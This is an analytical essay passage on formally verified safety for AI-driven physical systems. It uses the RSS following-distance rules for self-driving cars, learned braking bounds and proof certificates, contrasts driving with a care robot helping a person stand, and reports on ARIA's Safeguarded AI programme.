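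Waymo, which operates its own fleet, says that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. Axios cautions that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate, since rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path. The adoption of learned planners is reasonable evidence that they drive well enough to sell, which fits the recent benchmark results, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they need a formal check.

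### A bound is not a forecast

Chess programs that learn their strategy have displaced those with hand-written strategy, but people still write the rules they follow. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays it well. A safety specification is similarly simpler than a planner, since it only has to describe what is unacceptable. But the rules of chess define the game, whereas an RSS braking limit can be wrong for actual road conditions.

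The companies' choices fit this distinction. Mobileye replaced its planner with a trained one and kept RSS, while nothing in Tesla's account suggests it ever had a formal specification to drop. The argument would be stronger if a company had run driverless cars under a formal specification, then removed it and kept the same safety record.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of a large network are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees, but answers that the proofs concern the world model rather than the network. Driving supports this answer, because the RSS proof does not examine the planner's internals.

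The kind of world model in RSS also matters, because it bounds other drivers' behaviour instead of predicting it. A forecasting network might give a 90% chance that the car ahead will hold its speed. RSS assumes only that the car won't brake harder than 8 m/s², and its proof covers every pattern of braking within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. Their model would specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check all of them. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation" if the set includes whatever really happens.

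More data can improve a forecast without making the bound on braking obsolete. But a single car that exceeds the bound by braking at 10 m/s² proves it wrong, however accurate the forecasts are.

In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. The motorway example gives a partial test. Raising the front car's assumed braking to 12 m/s², which covers modern cars, lengthens the safe distance only from 116 to 135 metres. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly gives 172 metres, which is safe behind any car that doesn't reverse. A car could keep that distance on an empty road, but hardly in dense traffic.

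A sound and usable bound exists for the front car's braking, but nobody has shown the same for everything else the proof needs, such as the grip of the self-driving car's own tyres or the reliability of its perception. Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model only replaces one problem with another. In RSS, this helps when the new problem is easier, as it is for braking, but it helps much less with perception.

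### Could a network supply the bounds?

The proof doesn't depend on where the braking limits come from. Instead of a fixed 8 m/s², a network could estimate a limit for each vehicle ahead, perhaps 6 m/s² for a loaded lorry and 12 m/s² for a sports car. At 108 km/h, the self-driving car would then follow the lorry at 97 metres and the sports car at 135 metres. The proof requires each estimate to be above the self-driving car's own minimum braking rate, so the software would have to reject any that wasn't.

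The guarantee would then hold only if the network's estimate was right. If the lorry can actually brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 50 metres instead of 75, and a car that makes the least response RSS allows hits it at about 51 km/h. Engineers could prevent such errors from weakening the original guarantee by letting the network raise the limit above 8 m/s² but never lower it. The car would be safer behind sports cars but couldn't follow lorries any more closely, so this version wouldn't reduce the caution that is a drawback of RSS.

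Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in a model affect a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car checks its bounds once a second and has to meet Mobileye's target of no more than one failure in ten million hours. The formula guarantees this only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The real requirement is looser, because a wrong limit does no harm unless the driver ahead also brakes hard, but someone would have to measure how much looser.

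Learning could also help with the proof itself. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, proposes training networks to find certificates, which are mathematical objects that imply a system is safe. A small, trusted program can check a certificate much more easily than anyone could find one. Strauss and Mitsch's proof of the RSS following rule relies on a simple hand-written equivalent, the condition that the rear car's stopping point never lies beyond the front car's. For a complicated junction, a network might find a condition that no engineer would think of.

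If the network proposed a bad certificate, the checker would reject it. No such checker exists for the claim that lorries brake at no more than 6 m/s², which only measurements can support. A network can therefore search for a proof without weakening the guarantee, but using a learned bound makes the guarantee depend on statistical evidence.

Another possibility is to keep the formal specification without proving that the system meets it. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) takes this approach because modern AI systems are too opaque for most traditional verification. It breaks the specification and the driving scenarios into smaller parts and tests them in simulation, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

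Dalrymple and colleagues' own sketch of a self-driving car mixes these approaches. Its specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. Experts write part of the world model, and the car learns the rest from data. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system maintains a smaller core specification that needs weaker assumptions, and RSS could serve as that core.

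Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. A proof that assumes dry roads, for example, is most useful when a monitor can detect that the road may be icy and the proof may not apply.

### What made driving tractable

RSS benefits from several features of driving that many physical tasks lack. The table compares following another car with helping a frail person stand up from a chair, a task for a home-care robot.

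| Feature | Following another car | Helping a frail person stand |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Two speeds and a gap | Grip, balance, joint positions, strength and pain |
| Mechanics | Acceleration and braking in a line | Soft tissue, slipping clothes and a body that may go limp |
| Interactions | One pair of road users at a time | Robot, person, chair and floor together |
| Stopping action | Brake to a halt | None that works at every moment |
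| Fault | The rear driver must leave enough room | A duty of care with no simple physical test |

The most serious difference may be that the robot has no reliable way to stop safely. If the person's legs give way halfway up, freezing would leave them hanging from the robot's grip, letting go would drop them, and lowering them again works only if the chair is still behind them. A car can't just switch its controller off either, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but it can usually brake to a halt.

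The rules can also conflict. A tighter grip might prevent a fall but break a rib, so a limit on force and a rule against dropping the person could require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose definitions that avoid such contradictions between road users. They call it "a great challenge" to keep the definitions consistent when they cover junctions, pedestrians and hidden traffic.

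Fault also makes safe driving easier to define. A commenter on Dickson's post argues that engineers may be able to prove what a program does, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to list every way the rest of the world could be harmed. RSS avoids most of that list by counting only collisions that the car itself causes. A care robot can't divide responsibility as neatly, because part of its job is to protect the person from their own stumbles.

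The formal rules that researchers have checked for robots are much simpler. *VASO* (2026) lists three that apply to every plan for a small ground robot: stop after seeing a person, don't drive forward after seeing an obstacle, and stay below a speed limit. These rules suit a robot crossing a room. At 0.5 m/s, with a response time of half a second and braking of 1 m/s², it would stop within 38 centimetres. But the first rule would prevent a robot from helping a person stand up.

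Dalrymple and colleagues give household robots as one example, with the specification that "no harm comes to humans". The world model they sketch covers home layouts and the robot's own constraints. Helping someone stand would also require a model of that person's body and a definition of harm that distinguishes a firm grip from an injury. Even a correct specification wouldn't guarantee safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a verified program can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong or an action has an unexpected effect.

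Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers should design systems to be verifiable. For the care robot, this might mean a sling that supports the person's whole weight, which would make stopping much safer at any height. Road builders have already done something similar with lanes and traffic lights, which RSS relies on. But companies can't redesign everything their machines interact with, such as the brakes of other cars or the people a care robot helps.

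The outcome in driving is therefore a weak guide to other physical systems. Even if carmakers all dropped RSS because it slowed traffic, a warehouse robot could still use a similar rule, since it has no drivers waiting behind it. The care robot would still lack a safe way to stop even if RSS succeeded on every road.

### What advocates now promise for physical systems

Ammann's claims are narrower than the name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests. She lists self-driving cars, railways and passenger aviation among the approach's current or near-future applications. But she considers it less suitable where outcomes depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their behaviour.

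Driving seems to belong to that less suitable group, since one driver's sudden stop can cause a crash. RSS addresses this by limiting what each driver may do, which works for braking because physics limits how hard a car can brake and the law already assigns blame. This approach would be less useful for a robot helping a patient who might faint, because the robot can't work out how to catch her just from a limit on how fast she can fall.

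Hatfield-Dodds calls the agenda "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration project. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to provide one through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the programme's success will depend on showing that its AI gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". It mentions applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, but not driving.

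ARIA has since cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to faster-than-expected AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that the programme needs to make an impact sooner and that feedback is much faster in information technology.

Neither reason implies that formal models of physical systems had failed, and ARIA's existing physical projects will run to completion. But slow feedback is a disadvantage for such models. Engineers can rerun a proof about software within minutes of changing the code, but they have to wait for measurements to check a claim about how hard lorries brake or how a frail person falls.
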